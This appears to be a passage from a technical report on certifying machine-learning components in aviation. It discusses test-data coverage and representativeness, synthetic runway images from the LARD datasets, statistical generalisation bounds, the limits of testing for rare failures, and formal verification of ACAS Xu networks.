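Suppose a test set for the detector contains 500 daylight images and 500 dusk images, but only a tenth of real approaches take place at dusk. The test set is complete with respect to light but not representative. If the detector misses 1 per cent of runways in daylight and 5 per cent at dusk, it will miss 3 per cent in the test but only 1.4 per cent in service. Developers can correct for this by weighting the results by the real proportions, if they know them.

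Suppose another set of 1,000 images contains 100 taken at dusk and 100 taken in haze, the same proportions as in service, but none taken in haze at dusk. Each parameter follows its distribution, but the combination that is probably hardest for the detector is missing. Completeness helps developers find the conditions in which a detector fails, but they need representativeness to estimate how often it will fail in service.

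A second DLR team, with some of the same members, measured representativeness for two collision-avoidance networks. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the target share P of each bin with its observed share Q:

D = Σ P ln(P/Q).

D is zero when the distributions match. For the set with equal numbers of daylight and dusk images, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The researchers suggest treating values from 0.30 to 0.50 as poor and higher values as failures, but no authority has adopted these limits.

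The simulated encounters covered 89.65 per cent of the bins for height difference between the aircraft, but their distribution still had a divergence of 1.04 from the target. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target distribution spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. Experts had chosen that target without operational data, and real encounters may well cluster near zero too. The failure to match the target could therefore be due to the target as much as the data.

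EASA suggests a chi-squared test, among others, for this comparison. With 1.97 million rows of data for each system, the test rejected the match even for time to closest approach, which fit its target almost perfectly, because even tiny differences are statistically significant in a large enough sample. The researchers therefore added Cramér's V to measure the size of the difference. They define it as √(χ²/n), where n is the number of samples.

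Their published values of V appear to be about ten times too small for that formula. When two distributions nearly match, V² is roughly twice the divergence. The time to closest approach in the horizontal system has a divergence of 0.0019, so its V should be about 0.06, but the paper gives 0.0060. Dividing by the square root of one less than the number of bins would explain the difference. If so, V for the height difference is about 1.7, a clear failure, rather than the published 0.17, which the researchers rate as good.

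### Counting cells and pairs

Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations, and a test set of 10,000 images can cover at most about 0.1 per cent of them. Pairwise coverage, which EASA anticipates in its guidance, requires only that every bin of each parameter occur at least once with every bin of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of bins, for a total of 1,125. Each image covers 45 of these combinations, one from each pair, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all.

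Pairwise coverage can miss faults triggered only by a combination of three conditions. A detector might work under any two of low sun, a wet runway and worn markings, but fail when all three occur together. A set of 45 images can contain at most 5,400 of the 15,000 possible combinations of three values. One image per pair is also too few to estimate how often the detector fails under those two conditions.

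Full coverage is more realistic for a system with a few numerical inputs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried it on VerticalCAS, a research system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They merged related parameters where possible, identified which parameters depend on each other, and removed combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divided the rest into cells and counted how many contained at least one test case.

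VerticalCAS has five inputs: the height difference (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time to closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values). These make 55,296,000 cells. The researchers ignored the previous advice and considered only intruders in level flight, which left 192,000. They then used the aircraft's maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, about 53 feet per second, to calculate the largest height difference from which a near miss is still possible with τ seconds left:

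h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

With ten seconds left, for example, they could ignore height differences above 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 cells.

The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data reached only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62 per cent. Before the last two reductions, the data had reached 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36 per cent. The low figures do not count against the method, because the researchers had not generated the data to cover the cells. Their script listed the 74,415 empty cells, which engineers can use to define new simulations.

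The reductions deserve as much scrutiny as the percentages. Stefani and colleagues' claim that they discard no safety-relevant combination seems too strong. An aircraft 300 feet above an intruder and climbing is safe only if it keeps climbing. If the network wrongly advised it to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, it could reach the intruder's height about 12 seconds after starting to descend. Tests that leave out separating aircraft would not expose that error. Tests that ignore the previous advice could likewise miss an error that occurs only after the system has advised a climb.

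The researchers stress that a covered cell shows only that someone tested the network there, not that its answer was correct. For a runway detector, a single test is even weaker evidence, because a cell such as "dusk, 2 nautical miles, 3 degrees" includes approaches to every airport in the world.

### The LARD images

Filling thousands of cells with test flights would cost too much, so developers generate images. The best-known open collection, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), comes from Airbus and French research organisations. The 2023 version has 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways. Its test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and only 103 real ones, taken from landing videos and labelled by hand. Labelling synthetic images takes almost no work, because once someone has located a runway's corners, software can calculate where they appear in any view.

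*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to about 110,000 images from five generators, covering 260 airports. Half the airports are used for training and half for testing, so no runway appears in both. The original covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. LARD 2.0 still assumes good weather.

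They planned about 30,000 images per generator but kept between 18,000 and 26,000. They rejected, for example, views from inside a hillside and runways with smeared markings. Such rejections are unlikely to be random, since they fall most heavily on mountain airports and places with poor satellite pictures. Developers should therefore measure coverage on the images they keep rather than the images they planned.

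The researchers also labelled runways just outside the ODD, where a parameter exceeded its normal range but stayed within twice the limit. A detector trained to find only runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways. A second detector, trained on both groups, found 7,808. Training slightly beyond the ODD thus makes a detector more reliable near the boundary. However, engineers cannot expect the detector to stop producing answers once the aircraft leaves the ODD, so they need a separate monitor to detect when that happens.

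### From synthetic to real images

*Scalable Modular Synthetic Data Generation for Advancing Aerial Autonomy* (2022) divides the difference between synthetic and real images into an appearance gap and a content gap. The appearance gap covers how things look, such as the texture of tarmac. The content gap covers which objects appear and how they are arranged, such as maintenance vehicles that a simulator leaves out. Better graphics reduce the appearance gap but not the content gap.

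A detector can perform poorly even when moved from one simulator to another. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other generators. Training on all five gave the best average result. They tested only on synthetic images, so their results do not show how well the detectors would work on real ones.

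Airbus has a small private set of real images for that purpose. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) combined 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports with 10,000 X-Plane images, half of them at night, from 199 airports. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. The scores are average precision out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds more runways, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes.

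| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, with a penalty for representing real and synthetic runways differently | 67.50 | 43.75 |

Synthetic images clearly helped, although the night scores remained far below the daytime ones. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the night images, because the synthetic set also included ten times as many airports and the researchers report no night score for a detector trained on synthetic daytime images alone. The detector trained on X-Plane images did almost as well on real daytime images as the one trained on real images, so poor transfer between simulators does not necessarily mean poor transfer to real images.

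Synthetic images carry more risk in a test set than in a training set. A good test on real images can reveal errors that a detector learned from synthetic ones, but a test on images with the same flaw may hide those errors. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google's undisclosed processing of its satellite images may introduce biases. Cappi and colleagues leave the justification for accepting synthetic images to future work. Comparing a detector's outputs on real and synthetic views of the same runway is one useful check, and LARD sets aside five runways for studying transfer between the two kinds of image.

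### Maturity of the coverage methods

| Method | Maturity step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defining ODD parameters and tracing them to the OD | 3 | EASA sets an objective for it |
| Tables for the OD and ODD | 2 | Werner and colleagues, collision avoidance |
| Converting the ODD into image properties | 2 | Cappi and colleagues, runway images |
| Coverage of cells | 3 | EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into cells |
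| Pairwise coverage | 3 | EASA anticipates it |
| Chi-squared test of representativeness | 3 | EASA names it |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence and Cramér's V | 2 | Stefani and colleagues, collision avoidance |
| Synthetic images | 2 | LARD, and Chigot and colleagues |

The chi-squared test has a higher grade than the measures that replaced it in the DLR study, even though it failed there.

### A condition nobody listed

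The ODD table above has no row for the dark rubber that tyres leave where aircraft touch down, yet a detector could learn to rely on it, as it could on the green grass beside European runways. LARD 2.0 uses the world's busiest airports, where such marks are probably common, so a developer with similar data could fill every cell of the table and still have a detector that misses a newly resurfaced runway. Performance can drop sharply when a condition is missing from the training data. The detector trained only on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its score at night.

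Werner and colleagues assume that any condition missing from the table has no effect, and require engineers to validate that assumption. To find omissions, engineers can divide the surroundings into layers and examine each one. They can also follow the light from the runway to the camera and list everything that could change it, which would probably include rubber on the tarmac. Other options are to search existing standards and other data sets, and to ask independent experts to review the result. But these techniques depend on people recognising what matters to a network, and Werner and colleagues concede that developers often cannot tell which patterns matter most.

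Cappi and colleagues propose looking at what the trained network uses. They first sort visual features by how much a detector should depend on them. It needs the runway's shape and main markings. Tyre marks or a control tower may help, but the detector must still work without them, and the colour of the surrounding land should make no difference. They also list features that rule out a runway, such as cars or a motorway's central divider. Engineers then apply explanation methods to correct detections and look for features the network should not need. If tyre marks stand out, the engineers can edit them out of the images, as they would the grass, to check whether the detector depends on them. Even a faithful explanation helps only if someone recognises the feature in it.

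A random sample can include a condition that nobody has listed. If one runway in 100 is newly resurfaced, a random sample of 500 runways has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance falls to 5 per cent for a condition that affects one runway in 10,000. The sample size is the number of runways, not images, so 10,000 photographs of 40 runways would have a one-in-three chance of including a resurfaced one.

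## Generalisation and what testing can prove

Coverage measures show where developers tested a runway detector. An authority also needs to know whether the error rate they measured will hold on approaches that nobody photographed. Let R be the detector's error rate over its operational design domain (ODD), with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can observe R directly. The generalisation gap is the difference between R and the error rate on the training data. A detector that misses 0.1 per cent of the runways in its training images and 2 per cent in service has a gap of 1.9 percentage points.

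The generalisation bound in EASA's W-shaped process is a limit on this gap, stated with a level of confidence. An example is "at most 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence", though EASA does not prescribe either figure.

### A frozen model and a held-out test

The simplest bound uses images that played no part in development. If developers freeze a model and then run it on n independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error rate R exceeds the measured rate r by ε or more:

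P(R − r ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 0.0122 for 10,000 images. A detector that misses 50 of them, or 0.5 per cent, therefore has a true miss rate of at most about 1.7 per cent, with 95 per cent one-sided confidence. The margin depends only on the number of images and the confidence level, so it is the same however many weights the network has, and developers can calculate it before training.

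Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including rates near 50 per cent, where results vary most by chance. The upper limit it gives is therefore higher than necessary when errors are rare. For 50 misses in 10,000, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives an upper limit of about 0.63 per cent.

Both calculations assume that the test images are a random sample of operational conditions and that the team did not use them to choose the model. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee. If a team fixes 100 models in advance and picks the best, it can correct for this by replacing ln 20 with ln 2,000, which widens the margin from 1.2 to 1.9 points. The correction does not cover models that engineers design after studying the test failures. Durand and colleagues therefore give the test images to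 a separate certification team, which runs each model and returns the results. This team may describe the conditions in which a model failed, but it does not share the images.

### Bounds from the model's complexity

A bound based on the training data has to allow for the fact that training chose the model to fit those data. One way is to make the bound hold for every model that training could have chosen. If there are N of them, the margin becomes

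ε = √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n).

A network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 5.5 million. With 25,000 training images the margin is 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 1.1 billion images.

The margin is much smaller for small networks. A collision-avoidance network of the ACAS Xu type has about 13,000 weights, and developers can easily generate training examples from its table of correct advice. With 100 million randomly drawn examples, the same formula gives a margin of 1.9 points.

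Weights that vary continuously have infinitely many settings, so theorists replace the count with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. For neural networks it grows at least roughly in line with the number of weights, so the bounds remain useless for large networks. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels, which the networks memorised almost perfectly. This shows why the approach struggles, because a bound that depends only on the family of models must cover a network that memorised random labels as well as one that learned to find runways.

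PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take account of what training actually found. Engineers choose a probability distribution P over the weights before they see the data, and a distribution Q around the trained weights afterwards. With confidence 1 − δ, the average error of networks drawn from Q exceeds their average training error by at most

√((D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

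where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The bound is tight if training ended close to where the engineers expected. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used a method of this kind on a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, and obtained a bound of about 16 per cent when the error on test images was about 3 per cent. This was an achievement for a network with far more weights than training examples. It was still five times the measured error, and it applied to a network that redraws its weights at random for each prediction, which no one would install in an aircraft.

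For a large runway detector, only the held-out test gives a usable bound. Complexity bounds may still help engineers choose between small models, and they do not use up any test images.

### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

A detector with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials without a failure. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so for a detector that passes every trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A detector with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, but this does not mean that the rate is below the limit with 95 per cent probability.

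| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Durand and colleagues allow their detector to miss one runway in 10,000 approaches. Their company's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so it could have collected 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. At that rate, collecting 3 billion approaches would take over 140,000 years.

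### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in less than six minutes. Consecutive frames show the same runway in the same light through the same lens, so if the detector misses the runway in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Ten thousand frames from two approaches therefore provide little more information about how the detector will perform on new approaches than two independent samples would.

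Durand and colleagues used a test set of 3,488 real images from nine flights. They split their data so that images from one landing never appear in both the training and test sets. This prevents the detector from being tested on near-copies of its training images, but it does not make the test images independent of each other.

Survey statisticians handle the same problem when they interview several people in each household. If each group contributes m observations and any two observations in a group have correlation ρ, then n observations are worth about

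n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The nine flights contributed about 388 images each. The table shows what a perfect score on this test set would establish under different assumed correlations. (Durand and colleagues report neither a perfect score nor a correlation.)

| Assumed correlation within a flight | Equivalent independent images | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,488 | 0.09% |
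| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 9 | 28% |

Even a modest correlation raises the limit nearly fortyfold. The formula describes how averages vary, so the last column is approximate when no failures occur, but a more exact formula would still not make nine flights equivalent to thousands of independent trials. It is safer to count trials in the unit the requirement uses. If the requirement is per approach, each approach is one trial, and the team should define in advance what counts as a failed approach, such as losing the runway for more than two seconds.

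Dependence also undermines a common argument about brief misses. If a detector misses 1 per cent of frames, the probability of missing ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰ when the misses are independent, but it could be close to 1 per cent when one patch of glare causes all ten.

Landing approaches can also depend on each other, for example when a crew flies several to the same airport in one afternoon. Durand and colleagues deliberately train their detector on every runway where the airline expects to use it, including alternates, and call this "healthy operational overfitting". This is sensible for a cargo network with known destinations, but a test at those airports does not support claims about other airports.

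### The MLEAP project

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find workable methods for the hardest parts of learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and reported in May 2024. Their findings are their own opinion and do not bind EASA. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, summarise work on three applications:

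- transcribing air traffic control speech in several accents, with a target of at most 10 per cent of words wrong;
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy;
- replacing the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks.

The teams tried methods on small public data sets before applying them to these tasks. For data quality, they identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and found no tool that could isolate any of them. They concluded that applicants need to combine several tools with expert judgement.

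The test set of damage photographs had 522 images of dents and three of lightning strikes, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report. If each image counts as one independent trial, the dent images are enough to confirm the 95 per cent target with up to 17 misses. For lightning strikes, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 63 per cent even if the detector missed none of the three. A detector that found every dent and no lightning strike would still score 99.4 per cent on the combined set. Galibert and colleagues make the general point that an accuracy of 95 per cent means little until someone examines how the 5 per cent of errors are distributed.

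The consortium also enlarged the lightning data with altered copies of existing images, and a plot of the enlarged data looked much more evenly filled. The copies may help training, but those made from 28 training photographs still count as at most 28 independent samples in a statistical claim.

The teams compared several generalisation bounds on networks that classify pictures of clothing, then computed bounds for the aviation models. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Some bounds based on the size of the weights were misleading, because they tended to be lower for models that generalised less well. For ACAS Xu, where some kinds of advice are much rarer than others, the teams tried two remedies for the imbalance, but neither clearly improved generalisation.

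The project's third task concerned robustness, or performance on disturbed or unusual inputs. Galibert and colleagues consider statistical tests suitable for measuring stability, bias and variance, but only by sampling. They would rely on field trials and expert review alone only for less critical functions. They recommend combining methods, including formal proofs where feasible.

The consortium recommends a six-step development process. Developers first qualify the data and estimate how much they need. They design the model and set acceptance criteria, then train the model and evaluate it with technical measures and indicators that matter to the operator. If the model falls short, they return to the data. They test it again on the target computer, and repeat the evaluation whenever the system's requirements change. The consortium also recommends supplementing generalisation bounds with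 hypothesis tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, which attaches error-controlled ranges to outputs.

EASA had looked to the MLEAP project for the means of compliance it lacked, but for deep networks the project provided good practice and no usable complexity bound. In September 2026, EASA was still suggesting that authorities ask applicants how they verify generalisation, but it gave no standard for judging the answers.

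### Butler and Finelli's argument

Testing may be able to show that a level C detector is reliable enough. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can never do this for the most critical software. They were writing about conventional programs.

1. Life-critical software may fail only about once in 10⁷ to 10⁹ hours.
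2. To demonstrate such a rate by running the software, engineers need a test time of at least the same order. By the 3/n rule, a thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years to reach 3 billion hours.
3. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which debugging uncovers faults, do not help. Engineers would have to check that the trend continues down to the required rate, and that takes equally long.
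4. Redundancy does not help either. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 10⁸ only if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would take as long as testing a single program to the same rate.
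5. Engineers therefore cannot establish such low failure rates by testing.

The conclusion concerns what anyone can show. A program might be that reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

The second premise needs some adjustment for a neural network. A computer that handles 1,000 images a second can process 3 billion in 35 days, and simulated encounters for a collision-avoidance network take even less computation. The obstacle is obtaining 3 billion independent cases that represent real flying. If one real encounter in a million is of a kind the simulator never produces, more simulated encounters will not show how the network handles that kind.

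Durand and colleagues use simulation to reduce the number of trials. Their algorithm, Bayesian safety validation, runs the detector on a few simulated approaches and fits a simple statistical model that predicts where in the ODD it fails. It then chooses further approaches near the predicted boundary and weights the failure region by how often real approaches enter it. In a demonstration that varied distance and glide-path angle, they stopped after 33 iterations with an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the permitted rate. They stopped early to show how an applicant might respond, for instance by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles. The method is efficient because it assumes that failures form a regular region in the chosen parameters. A failure caused by dark rubber on the tarmac would not fit that assumption, and the method gives no upper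 limit on the failure probability it estimates.

Other replies to Butler and Finelli use evidence from outside the test. Suppose reviewers are 90 per cent sure that a component fails once in a billion trials, and assign the remaining 10 per cent to a rate of once in 100,000. After 300,000 trials without failure, the probability of the higher rate drops from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The expected failure rate is then about 6 in 100 million, far below the 1 in 100,000 that the test alone supports. But nearly all of that gain comes from the reviewers' initial 90 per cent confidence. Rushby's argument from probable perfection offers a basis for such confidence in conventional code, but not in a runway detector whose developers have already seen it fail.

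An applicant can also reduce the reliability that a learned component must demonstrate by placing it behind conventional checks. The applicant must then show that the checks work when the network fails, which is again Butler and Finelli's fourth premise. Some functions also have a requirement per demand. If a collision-avoidance system is needed once in 100,000 flight hours and fails on one demand in 10,000, it contributes one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours. Thirty thousand representative encounters could support the one-in-10,000 rate. The calculation does not cover unnecessary turns, which the system could command at any time.

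Service experience provides the largest samples. Ten thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year accumulate 30 million hours in the first year and 3 billion in a century. If no failures occur, the first year's hours are enough to support an upper limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. However, the authority has to decide on certification before this evidence is available, and the count restarts whenever the network is retrained unless the applicant can justify including the earlier version's hours.

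Butler and Finelli's argument still holds, despite these replies, for a learned component that could cause a catastrophe by itself. It is much weaker for a level C function with a target of 10⁻⁴, which is close to the limit that EASA has set for other reasons.

### A 2026 proposal for statistical certification

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) follows aviation's example and proposes a general certificate for AI systems, based on measured failure rates. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. The developer then estimates the failure probability with two existing tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs.

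RoMA works on one input at a time. It creates many slightly disturbed copies, runs the network on them, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often a score would cross a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs in one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

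Researchers compared RoMA's estimates with an exact count of the failing region on small ACAS Xu networks. The estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1 per cent, which is accurate enough to be useful for comparing designs. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out on slightly larger networks.

Levy and Perl go much further in their main example, an automatic braking system for cars with a permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They report no measured failure rate for the system. Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled images for a margin of 10⁻⁹ at the 99 per cent confidence they mention. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years.

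The assumption of normality is just as demanding. In a normal distribution, a tail probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 scores seldom extends much beyond three. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom has slightly heavier tails. Such a sample drawn from it would often pass a normality test, yet it puts about 400 times as much probability beyond six standard deviations as a normal distribution does. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normal, and that sampling can miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs.

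The certificate has two further gaps. The procedure starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses without any disturbance. It also gives a probability per image, whereas the target is per hour. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per frame could mean about one failure in 10,000 hours.

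The separation of roles is the stronger part of the proposal. If an authority publishes the acceptable rate and the test conditions in advance, a developer cannot choose them after seeing the results. Aviation authorities already do this for failure conditions, but not for the performance of individual learned components.

### Maturity of the statistical methods

| Method | Maturity step | Basis |
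|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bounds as a class | 3 | EASA asks for one, without choosing among techniques |
| VC and PAC-Bayes bounds | 1 | General image recognition |
| Performance measured on a held-out test set | 3 | Part of EASA's W-shaped process |
| Splitting data by landing sequence | 2 | Durand and colleagues, runway images |
| Correcting the sample size for dependent frames | 1 | Established in survey statistics |
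| Bayesian safety validation | 2 | Durand and colleagues, simulated approaches |
| RoMA | 2 | Collision-avoidance networks |
| Two-stage certificate with gRoMA | 1 | Levy and Perl, car braking, without a measured failure rate |

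## Robustness and formal verification

Testing a network on a random sample of inputs can miss a narrow range in which it fails. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range because it analyses the network's arithmetic instead of running examples. A program called a verifier is used to prove that a property holds throughout the range or to find a counterexample, meaning an input that violates it. If the verifier does neither within its time limit, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

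### Local robustness

Researchers most often check a property called local robustness. Take a network that assigns a class to an input x₀, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it assigns the same class to every input x for which

max |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε.

No number in x may differ from the original by more than ε. In a 512-by-512-pixel colour image, changing each value by at most one brightness level in either direction allows up to 3^786,432 images, a number with about 375,000 digits.

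A runway detector outputs corner positions rather than a class, so its requirement limits how far the corners may move. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes such a requirement as a maximisation problem. Engineers set a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each output around a reference input. For a disturbed input Z, the worst violation is

g(Z) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ, lᵢ − fᵢ(Z)).

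The property holds if g never exceeds zero for any Z in the range, for example within 5 per cent of the reference.

Aviation documents often call this property stability. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) distinguishes stability around training points from generalisation between them, and reserves "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD). EASA also applies "stability" to the learning algorithm, meaning that a small change in the training process does not produce a very different model. An applicant therefore has to state which of these properties a "robustness" result covers.

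A network can be locally robust without being accurate. For example, a network that reports a runway in the centre of every image is perfectly robust but has no practical use. If a detector misidentifies a taxiway as the runway, a robustness proof at that image shows only that it will repeat the error under slight noise. Local robustness also does not make the aircraft safe, since safety depends on what the pilot, the autopilot and other systems do with a series of outputs. Vidot and colleagues therefore treat local robustness as a partial demonstration of the intended function.

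### How a verifier works

A network with two neurons is enough to show the main techniques. Its inputs, a and b, are readings from two altimeters, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its output y measures their disagreement:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5.

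Interval arithmetic tracks the smallest and largest possible values through the network. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding them gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, which is too wide to prove the requirement. The true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated, although h₁ reaches 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when a = 0 and b = 1. In a deep network, this overestimate usually grows from layer to layer.

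Linear bounds keep some of the relationship between h₁ and h₂. Write z for a − b. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (1 + z)/2, so h₁ ≤ (1 + z)/2. By the same argument, h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding these bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement. In practice, the cancellation is rarely this complete. Interval and linear bounds are both forms of abstract interpretation, in which a verifier calculates with a simple shape that contains every possible value. If the whole shape satisfies the property, so does the network, but if part of the shape violates it, the network may still be safe because the shape can include values the network never produces.

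Case splitting removes the slack altogether. Each ReLU is either active, and passes its input through, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and a standard solver can find its maximum. With a ≥ b, h₂ is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. The other case is the mirror image. Two families of solver organise this search:

- Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. They look for a set of ReLU states and inputs that violates the property, and rule out whole groups of states when they reach a contradiction.
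- Mixed-integer solvers represent each state by a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If the input z to a ReLU lies between L (negative) and U (positive), the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Ud and h ≤ z − L(1 − d) force h to equal ReLU(z).

Both always reach an answer given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

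In branch and bound, the verifier first calculates a quick bound for the whole problem and splits the problem only if that bound is too loose. Suppose it splits the altimeter example at a = 0.5. In the lower half, a − b is at most 0.5 and b − a is at most 1, so interval bounds give y ≤ 1.5. The upper half gives the same limit, which completes the proof. Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on the states of neurons instead.

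The leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first among 13 tools. α,β-CROWN calculates the bounds on graphics processors and can also call a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

### ACAS Xu

The small collision-avoidance networks based on ACAS Xu became the standard test for verifiers. They replace a lookup table that was too large for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the optimisation originally produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. Designers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

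Researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs, five outputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks occupy about 2.4 megabytes.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. Reluplex first lets values violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. They tested it on ten properties.

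| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "no action" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same encounter: "no action" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: "no action" is not the advice | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
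| 4. Slower intruder ahead and moving away: "no action" is not the advice | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: sharp right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: no action | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a sharp turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a gentle left turn: no action or gentle left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
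| 9. Intruder near after a gentle right turn: sharp left turn | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: no action | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The settled cases took about ten days of computing. A network that violates property 2 gives "no action" the worst of its five scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, so it advises an unnecessary turn. Random testing might have found some of these violations, but it could not have produced the 130 proofs.

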